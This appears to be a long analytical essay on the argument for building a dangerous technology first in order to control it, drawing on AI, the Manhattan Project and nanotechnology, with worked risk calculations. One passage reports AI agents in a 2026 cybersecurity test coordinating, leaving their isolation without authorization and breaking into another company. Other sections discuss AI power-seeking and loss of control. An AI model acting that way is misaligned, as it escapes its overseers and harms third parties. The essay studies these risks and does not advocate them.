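# Building a dangerous technology first in order to control it: the argument and the concentration of power in AI

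## The argument and the five claims it rests on

The argument for controlled development starts from the belief that a technology is coming which nobody can stop, and which could do enormous harm if careless or hostile people get it first. Its proponents conclude that a careful actor should build it before those people do, in a limited form and under tight control, and use the resulting power to prevent an uncontrolled version from emerging. People have made this argument about atomic weapons and nanotechnology, and now make it mostly about artificial intelligence (AI).

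*Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character that the American AI company Anthropic wants its models to have, states the argument very briefly. Anthropic believes that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, but develops it anyway. It calls this a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Katja Grace, a critic of the argument, described the worry behind it in *Time* in 2023, which is that if a safer laboratory pauses, the future might be in the hands of a more reckless one.

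Both versions leave a good deal unsaid. Written out, the argument makes five claims:

1. Someone will build the technology anyway, probably with less care.
2. We can build it in a form we control.
3. Holding it lets us prevent the uncontrolled version.
4. We will use the power for that purpose only and remain answerable.
5. The harm prevented outweighs the risks and wrongs of getting there.

The "we" is whoever makes the argument, which might be a government, a company or a handful of researchers. Whether a claim is true can depend on which of them is making the argument.

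The conclusion depends on all five claims. If nobody else would build the technology, or if a ban could hold everyone back, the careful builder would be protecting the world from a danger that only the builder had created. Much of the public dispute is about whether the technology would be built anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wants to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

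If others would build the technology but the careful builder cannot control its own version, the careful project itself releases an uncontrolled technology. If the careful builder can control its own version but gains no influence over anyone else, the reckless projects continue and the world has one more dangerous project than before.

A builder that can stop everyone else may also use that power for other things. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists*, a newsletter essay, considers who might become a dictator through advanced AI: the head of a company, a government, or the AI itself. If the AI became dictator, the builder would have failed to control it (claim 2). Claim 4 has to rule out the other two. The argument also needs claim 5, because even a builder that keeps every promise might have started a war while gaining that power, or used force and deceit against people who had done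 nothing wrong.

### The terms

A modern AI model gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data, not from rules written by programmers, so developers often find out what a model can do only by testing it. Frontier AI companies are the few that train the most capable models of the day. In an early 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei counted Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, perhaps Meta and xAI, and possibly the Chinese newcomer DeepSeek. For a sense of scale, Anthropic has proposed rules that would cover only developers training models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover those developers only if they also had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research.

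Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly all intellectual work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived. By contrast, AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* calls superintelligence, as people usually picture it, incoherent, and treats AI as a tool that people can control without any technical breakthrough.

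Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It can fail if the developers specify a goal that is not quite what they want. It can also fail if they specify the right goal but the system learns a slightly different one, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain in *The Manhattan Trap*.

Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It differs from bad alignment, though people often confuse the two. If operators can still switch off a badly aligned system, they have a chance to repair it. The fear is of a system that pursues the wrong goal and can also prevent its operators from switching it off. Katzke and Futerman point out that a capable system might seek power in pursuit of almost any goal, including goals that look harmless, because power helps with most of them.

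In July 2026, OpenAI had roughly 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) working on cybersecurity tests, each in isolation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe how agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that the economic damage was minimal and nobody got hurt, but he is concerned about a swarm with the same faults and much greater abilities.

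### Why a lead in AI might be different

Claim 3 is hard to support without a reason to think AI differs from other technologies. A company that makes the best jet engines sells more engines, but it doesn't get to decide who else may build them.

AI could concentrate power partly because it would put whoever has it ahead in many fields at once. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei imagines a new country of 10 million Nobel-level polymaths in a datacenter. Such a workforce would speed up science and the economy, and it could also analyze intelligence and steer swarms of drones.

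The other part is that AI can help build better AI. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own figures, AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. If AI systems come to do all of the research, each improvement gives the company more and better researchers, who find the next improvement sooner. But research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so the pace of progress depends on which effect is stronger. Economists express this balance as a number, r, the returns to research effort. Progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r equals 1, and accelerates if r is above 1.

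Chan and colleagues cite estimates from historical data that r is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else limited progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

Such a speedup would widen a lead. At today's pace, a rival who is six months behind has a modest gap to close and can do it by hiring well or copying. Once the leader has been moving ten times as fast for six months, being six months behind equals five years of progress at today's pace.

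Chan and colleagues conclude that the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another work only while no actor is vastly better than the rest at thinking and carrying out plans. Automating the work of the state could also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be ruler needs. These two points lead to the worry about concentration of power, in which a few people can impose decisions on many without effective checks.

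There are many reasons to doubt that the runaway would happen, and Chan and colleagues give several of them. The estimates of r rest on limited data. AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and if the experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, limited computing power would slow progress and prevent the runaway. The evidence on this is mixed. Training a frontier model can also take three months or more, however clever the researchers are.

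Even a runaway in AI research would not necessarily give the leader power over its rivals. According to Katzke and Futerman, a decisive military advantage would require a very fast jump in capability, since otherwise other states could keep up with their own projects. The AI would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, since otherwise a weaker state could still threaten retaliation. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to undermine deterrence, and others' view that espionage would soon end the advantage. In an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. *AI as Normal Technology* goes further and predicts that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades.

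Some evidence seems to support the claim that a lead in AI research would widen. The further claim that the leader could then stop everyone else is much more speculative, because factories still have to produce an invention, procurement offices have to buy it, and armies have to adopt it before it gives anyone power.

### Three forms of the argument

So far the "we" has been left open. In the debate about AI it usually means one of three actors.

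A private group might try to get far enough ahead to carry out a pivotal act, a single action that uses advanced AI to prevent anyone else from building dangerous AI. The group would do this without authority from anyone, and by force if necessary.

A state might try to build superintelligence before a rival does, for fear of being at the rival's mercy. Katzke and Futerman examine the American version of this reasoning, in which a coalition of democracies would build superintelligence first through a crash program like the Manhattan Project and use its advantage to protect liberal democracy.

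A company might try to build frontier models more safely than its competitors, and rely on its example and its appeal to staff and customers to make them more careful too. Amodei calls this a race to the top, and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

These actors depend on the five claims in different ways. The company needs only a weak version of claim 3, since it hopes to influence its rivals and doesn't expect to stop them. But a developer that ignores its example can still release something dangerous, so the company prevents less harm to offset the risks of its own work. The private group needs the strong version of claim 3, and it has no voters or courts of its own to make claim 4 believable. A democratic state has both, but it also has rivals with nuclear weapons, who may act against it before it finishes.

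In practice, people combine these forms of the argument. Amodei argues for the safer competitor, but he also opposes a halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is the state's reason.

### How likely are all five together?

Take someone who finds each of the five claims fairly convincing and gives each an 80% chance of being true. (The numbers here are invented.) Suppose also that the claims are independent, so that learning the truth about one tells this person nothing about the others. The chance that all five hold is then

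0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about 33%. Someone can agree with every step and still have good reason to bet against the conclusion. For the whole to be more likely than not, each claim would need a probability of about 87%.

This is a useful check on overconfidence, but I wouldn't be the right word for anyone to lean on it much further.

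## Earlier uses of the argument for atomic weapons and nanotechnology

The atomic bomb is the closest thing there is to a test of the argument for controlled development. Scientists who dreaded the weapon urged their governments to build it before Hitler could. The project succeeded, and for four years the United States had the only atomic bombs. That makes it possible to compare the five claims with what happened. Nanotechnology is different because people made the argument in detail but nobody built the machines.

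### The fear of a German bomb

Einstein (1939) warned in *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to a bomb that could destroy a whole port if carried there by boat. The physicist Leo Szilard most likely wrote the letter, and Einstein signed it. The evidence about Germany was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments. Einstein suggested that someone keep the government informed, secure a supply of ore and find money for faster research, but he didn't ask for a bomb. By April 1940, he had heard that the German work had become secret and spread to a second institute, and he wanted the American work to go faster and on a larger scale.

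Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, reached the same conclusion independently. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls that the idea of a bomb occurred to him in February 1939 and that he tried to put it out of his mind, because he thought scientists should not work on weapons of mass destruction. But he worried that German scientists might not share his scruples. When Germany overran Poland that September, he decided to work on the bomb "in order that it should not be used". He reasoned that if Hitler had a bomb, only the threat of retaliation could deter him from using it.

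Rotblat's argument was more modest than the one people now make about AI. He wanted an Allied bomb to stop Germany from using one, but did not expect it to stop Germany from building one.

The belief in a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. German scientists had made the discoveries that the field rested on, and their government would not have hesitated to use the result. Even in June 1942, Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. But he had no intelligence from Germany, and assumed that German physicists knew what he knew and might have started earlier. He also wanted a bigger American program, and the warning helped him get it.

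The Germans did know most of what he knew. They concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort, which they could not manage, and that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either. So Germany stopped giving the bomb priority at about the time the United States moved from research to production.

The Allies took two years or more to be sure of this. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had decided that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project (the American bomb program), replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final while a German bomb remained a real possibility. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he spoke of the race in the past tense. In November, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an Allied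 mission that followed the troops into Europe, concluded from captured papers and laboratories that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves seems not to have been convinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had the German scientists and their material in custody.

Groves was understandably cautious, since a German bomb would have been a catastrophe even in the last months of the war. But it is very hard to prove that a secret program does not exist. The project had started on only a hint of a rival, yet Groves wanted near certainty that there was no rival before he would drop that reason for continuing.

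### How the purpose changed

Rotblat came to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, at the beginning of 1944. *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), his account of his time there, describes a dinner that March at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies and were losing thousands of people a day on the Eastern Front. Rotblat was shocked, but he stayed for the time being. The effort the bomb demanded even from the Americans already made a German bomb look unlikely to him, but he couldn't rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut.

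Then the Allied mission reached Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large project. According to the New York Review of Books, Rotblat heard this from James Chadwick, head of the British team, which convinced him to quit. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, apparently the only scientist to leave.

According to Rotblat, the most common reason the others stayed was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped when the German threat did, but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it. He wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently himself in a similar situation.

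Leaving was also difficult. Security officers produced a file of supposed evidence that Rotblat was a Soviet spy. He refuted it, but they still insisted that he not tell anyone why he was going, so his departure couldn't prompt his colleagues to discuss whether the project was still justified.

Rotblat's account needs some caution. His biographer, Brown, thinks the circumstances were far more complicated than Rotblat made them sound, though "no less noble" (*The physicist who fought war and cancer*, 2025). According to *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013), papers in his archive are inconsistent with parts of the story. Whatever his exact motives, work on the bomb continued after the German threat disappeared.

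The political leaders had other uses for the bomb in mind even before Goudsmit reported. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill met at Hyde Park and rejected a proposal to tell the world about the bomb to prepare for international control. They agreed that they might use a finished bomb against the Japanese "after mature consideration", according to the copy of the agreement that Churchill later sent the Americans in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Roosevelt had some doubts. A few days after the meeting, Vannevar Bush, who headed American wartime research, wrote in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive) that Roosevelt had asked him whether to use the bomb on Japan at all, or to test it at home and only threaten to use it.

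By June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the US government on atomic policy, had concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). The one outside check was a 1943 promise that neither the United States nor Britain would use the bomb on anyone else without the other's consent, and Britain consented. Minutes by Bundy and Makins, officials on the joint Anglo-American committee, concern this promise. Because the project was secret, voters in the two countries had no say, and most of their representatives did not know that a decision was being made.

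In *The Franck Report*, seven scientists in Chicago (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) tried to convince the government that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for a few years at most. The basic physics was common knowledge, and Soviet scientists could retrace the American steps. No country could monopolize uranium, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and almost certainly had some. American industry could make more and better bombs than a rival, but a larger stockpile would not protect American cities from a surprise attack. Without an international agreement, the arms race would start "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", and other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start.

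Franck and colleagues also argued that a country that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly used it would find it hard to persuade anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished. They proposed instead to show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They thought early use was a mistake even if international control was hopeless and a race was bound to come. In that case, they argued, the United States should delay even a demonstration, because each year of secrecy would add to its lead.

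American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Estimates of the dead by the end of the year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Defenders of the decision say that it ended a war that would have killed many more, and historians still disagree about how much the bombs contributed to Japan's surrender. But the bomb was not built to save lives in the war with Japan, and Japan was nowhere near having one. Rotblat and others like him had resolved to hold the weapon only as a deterrent, but they did not control its use, and the people who did had never made that commitment.

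### Four years of monopoly

Between August 1945 and August 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb. If a lead allows its holder to prevent others from building the technology, the United States had its best chance to do so in those years.

The American government first tried to reach an international agreement. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive), from early 1946, proposed that an international agency take over the dangerous parts of atomic work. The agency would need American knowledge, so the United States would lose its monopoly sooner under the plan. The report accepted this loss on the grounds that the monopoly would "inevitably disappear" anyway.

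The financier Bernard Baruch took a stricter version to the United Nations that June. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told the delegates that they had to choose between world peace and world destruction. He proposed an international authority over atomic energy with the power to punish violations, and no great power could veto the punishment. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that in return the United States would give up its superiority step by step. Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls the plan revolutionary, and it's hard to think of another country that offered to hand over its most powerful weapon while nobody else had it.

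The problem was the order of the steps. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable to the Australian government, reported that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when a system of control was working effectively, with punishments in place. Until then, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would have kept its arsenal and learned a good deal about Soviet industry.

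The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and would not give up its veto. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side changed its position in six months of debate, and the Soviet Union abstained when the proposal came to a vote on 31 December 1946. The United States was demobilizing its army and saw Soviet troops as a threat to eastern Europe, so it refused to surrender the bomb before adequate controls existed. It kept adding to its arsenal, and in July, soon after the talks began, it tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

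Much of this looks like the distrust that Franck and colleagues had predicted, but the plan might have failed even if the bomb had been introduced more gently. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collects Soviet documents that, in its editors' reading, show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin had by then ordered a crash program to build a Soviet bomb, and he might not have accepted any offer.

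After the Soviet Union turned down the Baruch proposals, the philosopher Bertrand Russell urged the countries that favored international control to form an alliance and threaten war unless the Soviet Union joined and let inspectors in. He expected it to give way. Asked about this on the BBC in 1959, Russell said he did not repent of it and agreed that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared for the other side to call the bluff. By then he had become one of the best-known campaigners against nuclear weapons. Brown describes his work with Rotblat on the manifesto and the conferences that brought together scientists from both blocs.

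Russell's proposal follows from the argument for controlled development once a rival refuses inspection, though it sounds extreme. The holder of a monopoly can then either let it lapse or use force to keep it. The threat might have worked, but it might also have started a war that the United States could not have won quickly, since it had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe.

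The United States let its monopoly lapse. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb closely copied from the one dropped on Nagasaki, using information from Fuchs and other spies. American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date. The Chicago scientists' estimate that other countries would need three or four years was much closer.

So the monopoly did not stop a second country from building nuclear weapons. It also did not stop the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments on eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948. It may have deterred an attack on western Europe, but it isn't clear that Stalin ever intended one.

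Defenders of the Manhattan Project can fairly point out that the United States did not use its atomic monopoly to conquer anyone, as many states in history would have tried to do. This is some evidence that a democracy can hold an overwhelming weapon without trying to rule the world. However, with so few bombs and a public tired of war, the United States could hardly have conquered and occupied the Soviet Union even if it had wanted to. A country with a lead in AI might not face such limits.

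The economist Kaushik Basu wrote in Mint in 2026 that atomic bombs were used in war only when one country had them, and that restraint took hold after others acquired them. He thinks the same may be true of AI, and that the United States therefore has no reason to develop it at full speed, even without an agreement with China. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that the spread of the bomb could make war less likely. The Federation of American Scientists traces the idea to him, and also finds signs of it in the physicist Niels Bohr's views during the Second World War.

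One war is limited evidence. The United States kept its monopoly for four years after Nagasaki and did not use the bomb again, even during the Berlin blockade, so the monopoly alone cannot explain the bombing of Japan. The Soviet bomb also led to decades of crises in which a mistake could have killed far more people than died in Japan. But Basu is right that Japan could not retaliate with atomic weapons. Anyone who seeks a decisive lead wants opponents who cannot retaliate, and atomic bombs have been used in war only against such an opponent.

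### Sealed laboratories for nanotechnology

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler made a more careful version of the argument in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined assemblers, molecule-sized machines that would build things by placing atoms and molecules one at a time. Assemblers could also build copies of themselves, which would make manufacturing very cheap. But an assembler that escaped and kept copying itself could consume everything, including living things, and a hostile state could design such machines as weapons.

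Drexler considered a ban on nanotechnology but rejected it because it would have to hold everywhere, and countries that respected it would leave the technology to those that didn't. He concluded that a leading group which others could trust should develop it first and use its lead to build defenses.

Under the plan, the group would first build assemblers that could do only a few things and could not survive outside the laboratory. Later work would take place in sealed laboratories, which Drexler pictured as thumb-sized devices with a microscopic workspace inside, built so that any attempt to open one would destroy its contents. Researchers could send in instructions and get results back, but no molecular machine could get out. They would use what they learned to design "active shields", swarms of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt bacteria.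 Once the shields were in place, more people could safely have the technology.

Unlike the founders of the Manhattan Project, Drexler had thought hard about how to keep the technology under control and exactly what a lead in developing it was for. A shield that only defends also requires less trust in its owner's character than a bomb does. But the shield has to work everywhere, so somebody has to release self-directing machines into the whole environment, and everyone else has to trust that the machines will only defend.

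Bill Joy, the chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, took this up in an essay for *Wired*, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He feared that a shield against replicators would itself be extremely dangerous, because it might attack the living world it was meant to protect, as an immune system attacks the body in autoimmune disease. He proposed relinquishment, or giving up the most dangerous lines of research in nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics, and noted that the United States had renounced biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Joy admitted that checking compliance would be harder than for any earlier weapon, because the knowledge was spread across private companies and had so many commercial uses, which Drexler would have said was why a ban would fail.

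Nobody has had to choose between them. Forty years after Drexler's book, there are no general-purpose assemblers, and in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need free-moving, self-copying machines. Relinquishment doesn't explain the absence of assemblers, since governments spent billions on nanotechnology in the meantime, mostly on more ordinary materials and devices. But the case is a warning to anyone who is sure that a feared technology is coming soon and that the only question is who will own it first. A government that started a crash program for assemblers in 1986 would have been racing toward something that no rival was about to build.

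### Where the comparison with AI fails

People now treat the Manhattan Project as a model for AI as well as a warning. In 2024, as Rendall and colleagues note, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a similar program to build AGI. The bomb's history is a poor guide to AI as a technology, but it does show how long people can go on believing they have a rival, and how little the founders' reasons matter once others control the result.

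Atomic bombs do not act by themselves, so keeping them under control meant guarding the weapons and their design. The Americans kept the weapons secure but failed to protect the design. Rendall and colleagues point out that a race for superintelligence would carry both of the dangers familiar from older arms races, being overtaken by a rival and stumbling into war, and would add the danger that the winner loses control of what it has made. Roosevelt could be confident that his own bomb would not act against him. A government or company that builds superintelligence can't assume this, so the argument for building it first depends much more on the claim that the builder can control its own version, which hardly anyone worried about in 1945.

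AI is also harder to count. Franck and colleagues suggested that inspectors could ration uranium ore or account for every pound of it. That would have been difficult, but inspectors can at least weigh ore. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two rivals could therefore each believe they were ahead, or behind, and be unable to find out by inspection.

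Another difference is that the physicists could tell when they had finished, because the bomb they tested in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 worked. In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), the philosophers Friederich and Dung argue that people often talk about alignment as if it were a similar problem, which enough clever people could solve once and for all. They say this view makes five assumptions: that a system is either aligned or not, that alignment is a natural kind (a category that exists regardless of how people classify things, like a chemical element), that the problem is mainly scientific and technical, that a solution is realistically achievable, and that there is a clear way to measure success. Any of these may be false. For example, a system could be aligned in some situations and not in others, or it could do exactly what its developers intend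 while everyone else objects to their intentions.

Friederich and Dung think that this way of talking may push society to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible. If alignment can be solved once and for all, it makes sense for a developer to solve it first, declare it solved and release the system. Otherwise, a careful developer can still try to make its systems safer than its competitors' systems, but it will have to decide how much risk is acceptable and when to stop testing, with rivals close behind. It will also have no single test that can confirm its success, as the Trinity test did for the atomic bomb.

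## The claim that someone will build it anyway

The physicists who wanted an American bomb in 1939 had to guess whether they had a rival, but AI companies can see one another's products. Several of these companies exist because their founders didn't trust whoever was ahead at the time.

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email, in which Altman also asked whether Y Combinator should start a Manhattan Project for AI and guessed that it could get many of the fifty or so best researchers. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation, according to Tom's Hardware's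 *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*.

Google had bought the AI research company DeepMind in 2014. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk writing in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

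Altman proposed a small elite team that would create the first AGI for the benefit of all, with five people in charge, including Musk and himself. Musk agreed, as The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* reports. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has since published, Altman added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI launched publicly that December. By September 2017, two of its other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, feared that its structure could let Musk become a dictator, just as Musk feared that DeepMind could create a dictatorship.

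The later companies have similar origins. According to Lawfare, Amodei left OpenAI because he feared it did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough, and founded Anthropic with some of his colleagues. Musk, who had wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google, left on bad terms and later started xAI (Fortune, 2023). When xAI appeared, Hagy (2023) wrote that Musk and Altman were racing each other to build AI because they agreed it could wipe out humanity.

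In his essay of September 2026, Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. In the November essay, he recalls wondering whether to work in the field at all. He decided that how dangerous AI is depends on how developers train their models, what safeguards they add and whether they are willing to hold a model back. A careful company could therefore make AI less dangerous overall than it would be without that company.

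### When joining lowers the risk

Whether that is true depends on four quantities. Let q be the chance that our company finishes first, and s the risk of disaster from our system if it does. Let r be the risk from the others if we stay out, and r′ the risk from them if we join and they still finish first. Joining lowers the total risk when

q·s + (1 − q)·r′ < r.

Say that we have a 30% chance of finishing first, that our system would carry a 10% risk, and that the others' systems would carry a 20% risk if we stayed out. (These numbers are invented.) If the others carry on exactly as before, r′ is also 20%, and joining brings the total risk down to

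0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%.

But suppose our entry alarms the others, who cut their testing short to keep up, and r′ rises to 25%. The total risk is then 20.5%, which is higher than if we had stayed out, even though our own system is only half as risky as theirs would have been without us. Entering increases the total risk whenever r′ is above about 24.3%.

So the others' risk can rise by only 4.3 percentage points before joining does harm. In general, this margin is q(r − s)/(1 − q). A newcomer with a 10% chance of finishing first has a margin of only 1.1 points, while a company with an even chance has 10. The margin also shrinks if the company has underestimated its own system's risk. If that risk is really 18%, the margin falls from 4.3 points to 0.9.

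The test favors the entrant in one respect, because it counts the risk from the entrant's system only if the entrant finishes first. An article in Lawfare objects to the idea of finishing first, since AI has no endpoint like the Moon landing in the space race. A system also doesn't have to finish first to do damage, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are an example.

If our system had a 10% chance of causing a disaster and the others' had a 20% chance, whoever finished first, and the two risks were independent, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. Joining would then make sense only if it reduced the others' risk from 20% to about 11% or less.

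People also disagree about what counts as a disaster. To Musk in 2016, it might have been a disaster even if DeepMind had built an AI that did exactly what its owners wanted. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that if AI transforms the world beyond recognition and remains aligned, he has trouble worrying much about who won the race. Someone who agrees with him should count mainly the risk of losing control, so whether Google or OpenAI builds the system matters only if one of them is more careful. Someone who agrees with Musk would give Google a much higher r from the start.

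Katja Grace's essay in Time lists several factors that determine whether rushing makes sense, including how much one developer's safety work protects everyone, how much the danger grows when more developers speed up, and how other developers respond. All of these affect r′. Much of the argument between Anthropic and its critics is about whether the company raises or lowers r′.

### The race to the top

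Amodei believes that Anthropic lowers the risk from AI. Many of the thousands of people the company has recruited chose it because of some responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about that practice. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in it after hearing this from a few candidates. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic also publishes its safety methods, which rivals can adopt, and its analyses of risk, which help the public oversee the industry.

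If a company influences its competitors enough, it doesn't need to finish first to do good. Suppose that Anthropic had no chance of finishing first but reduced the others' risk from 20% to 15%. The total risk would be 15%, which is lower than the 17% in the example where it had a 30% chance of finishing first and influenced nobody. This is why Amodei can deny that he wants to beat everyone else to safe AI.

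But he admits to "a real tension". A leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as an admission that Anthropic is running both a race to superintelligence and a race to the top, and induces its rivals to run both. He thinks this isn't a good bargain because what Anthropic regards as the top is still woefully inadequate, and especially since the company could pull its rivals upward from second place.

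The best recent evidence for the race to the top concerns outside evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving evaluators from other organizations the kind of access its own employees have. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman soon announced OpenAI would let independent evaluators in too. Later that month, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and the leading companies, recommended similar steps for the whole industry. OpenAI seems very unlikely to have made its announcement that month if Anthropic had not gone first.

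It is less clear how much of the practice is spreading. Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but writes that neither company has given evaluators full access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, expects that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's engineers and earn a fifth of what the engineers do will end up applying for jobs there. He notes that the government requires banks to have the in-house supervisors whom Amodei cites as a precedent.

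The evidence about recruits comes from Amodei himself. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has reason to praise its practices, so rivals could get a false impression of what recruits care about. The pressure also probably works best on practices that candidates can see and that require little sacrifice. A company that wants to impress a researcher has more reason to publish a risk report than to delay a model for months when no outsider would know why. And a race to the top would have little effect on a developer that doesn't compete for the same people, which might be the developer that matters most for r′.

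Some evidence suggests that Anthropic is willing to slow down. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei called this substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He also said that Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic's products came out on schedule in the meantime.

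Even if the delay is as Amodei describes it, its effect depends on what the others do with the six weeks. Suppose they use the time to catch up, and the company's chance of finishing first falls from 30% to 20%. With the other numbers as before, the total risk rises from 17% to 18%. The company would have to halve the risk of its own system, from 10% to 5%, to bring the total back to 17%. A delay helps much more if the others slow down too, and Amodei is now asking for legislation that would make them do so.

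The nonprofit METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers attributed much of this to help from AI. The estimate doesn't show how fast OpenAI and Google would be moving without Anthropic, and they had strong commercial reasons to hurry anyway. Amodei writes that Anthropic's record validates its strategy, but there is no record of a world without Anthropic to compare it with. It seems fairly clear that rivals copy some of its safety practices. Nobody has shown whether this outweighs the extra speed, and the two can be so closely balanced that a small change in speed could decide it.

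### How a race wears down precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to explain why competitors would cut back on safety even though a disaster would harm them all.

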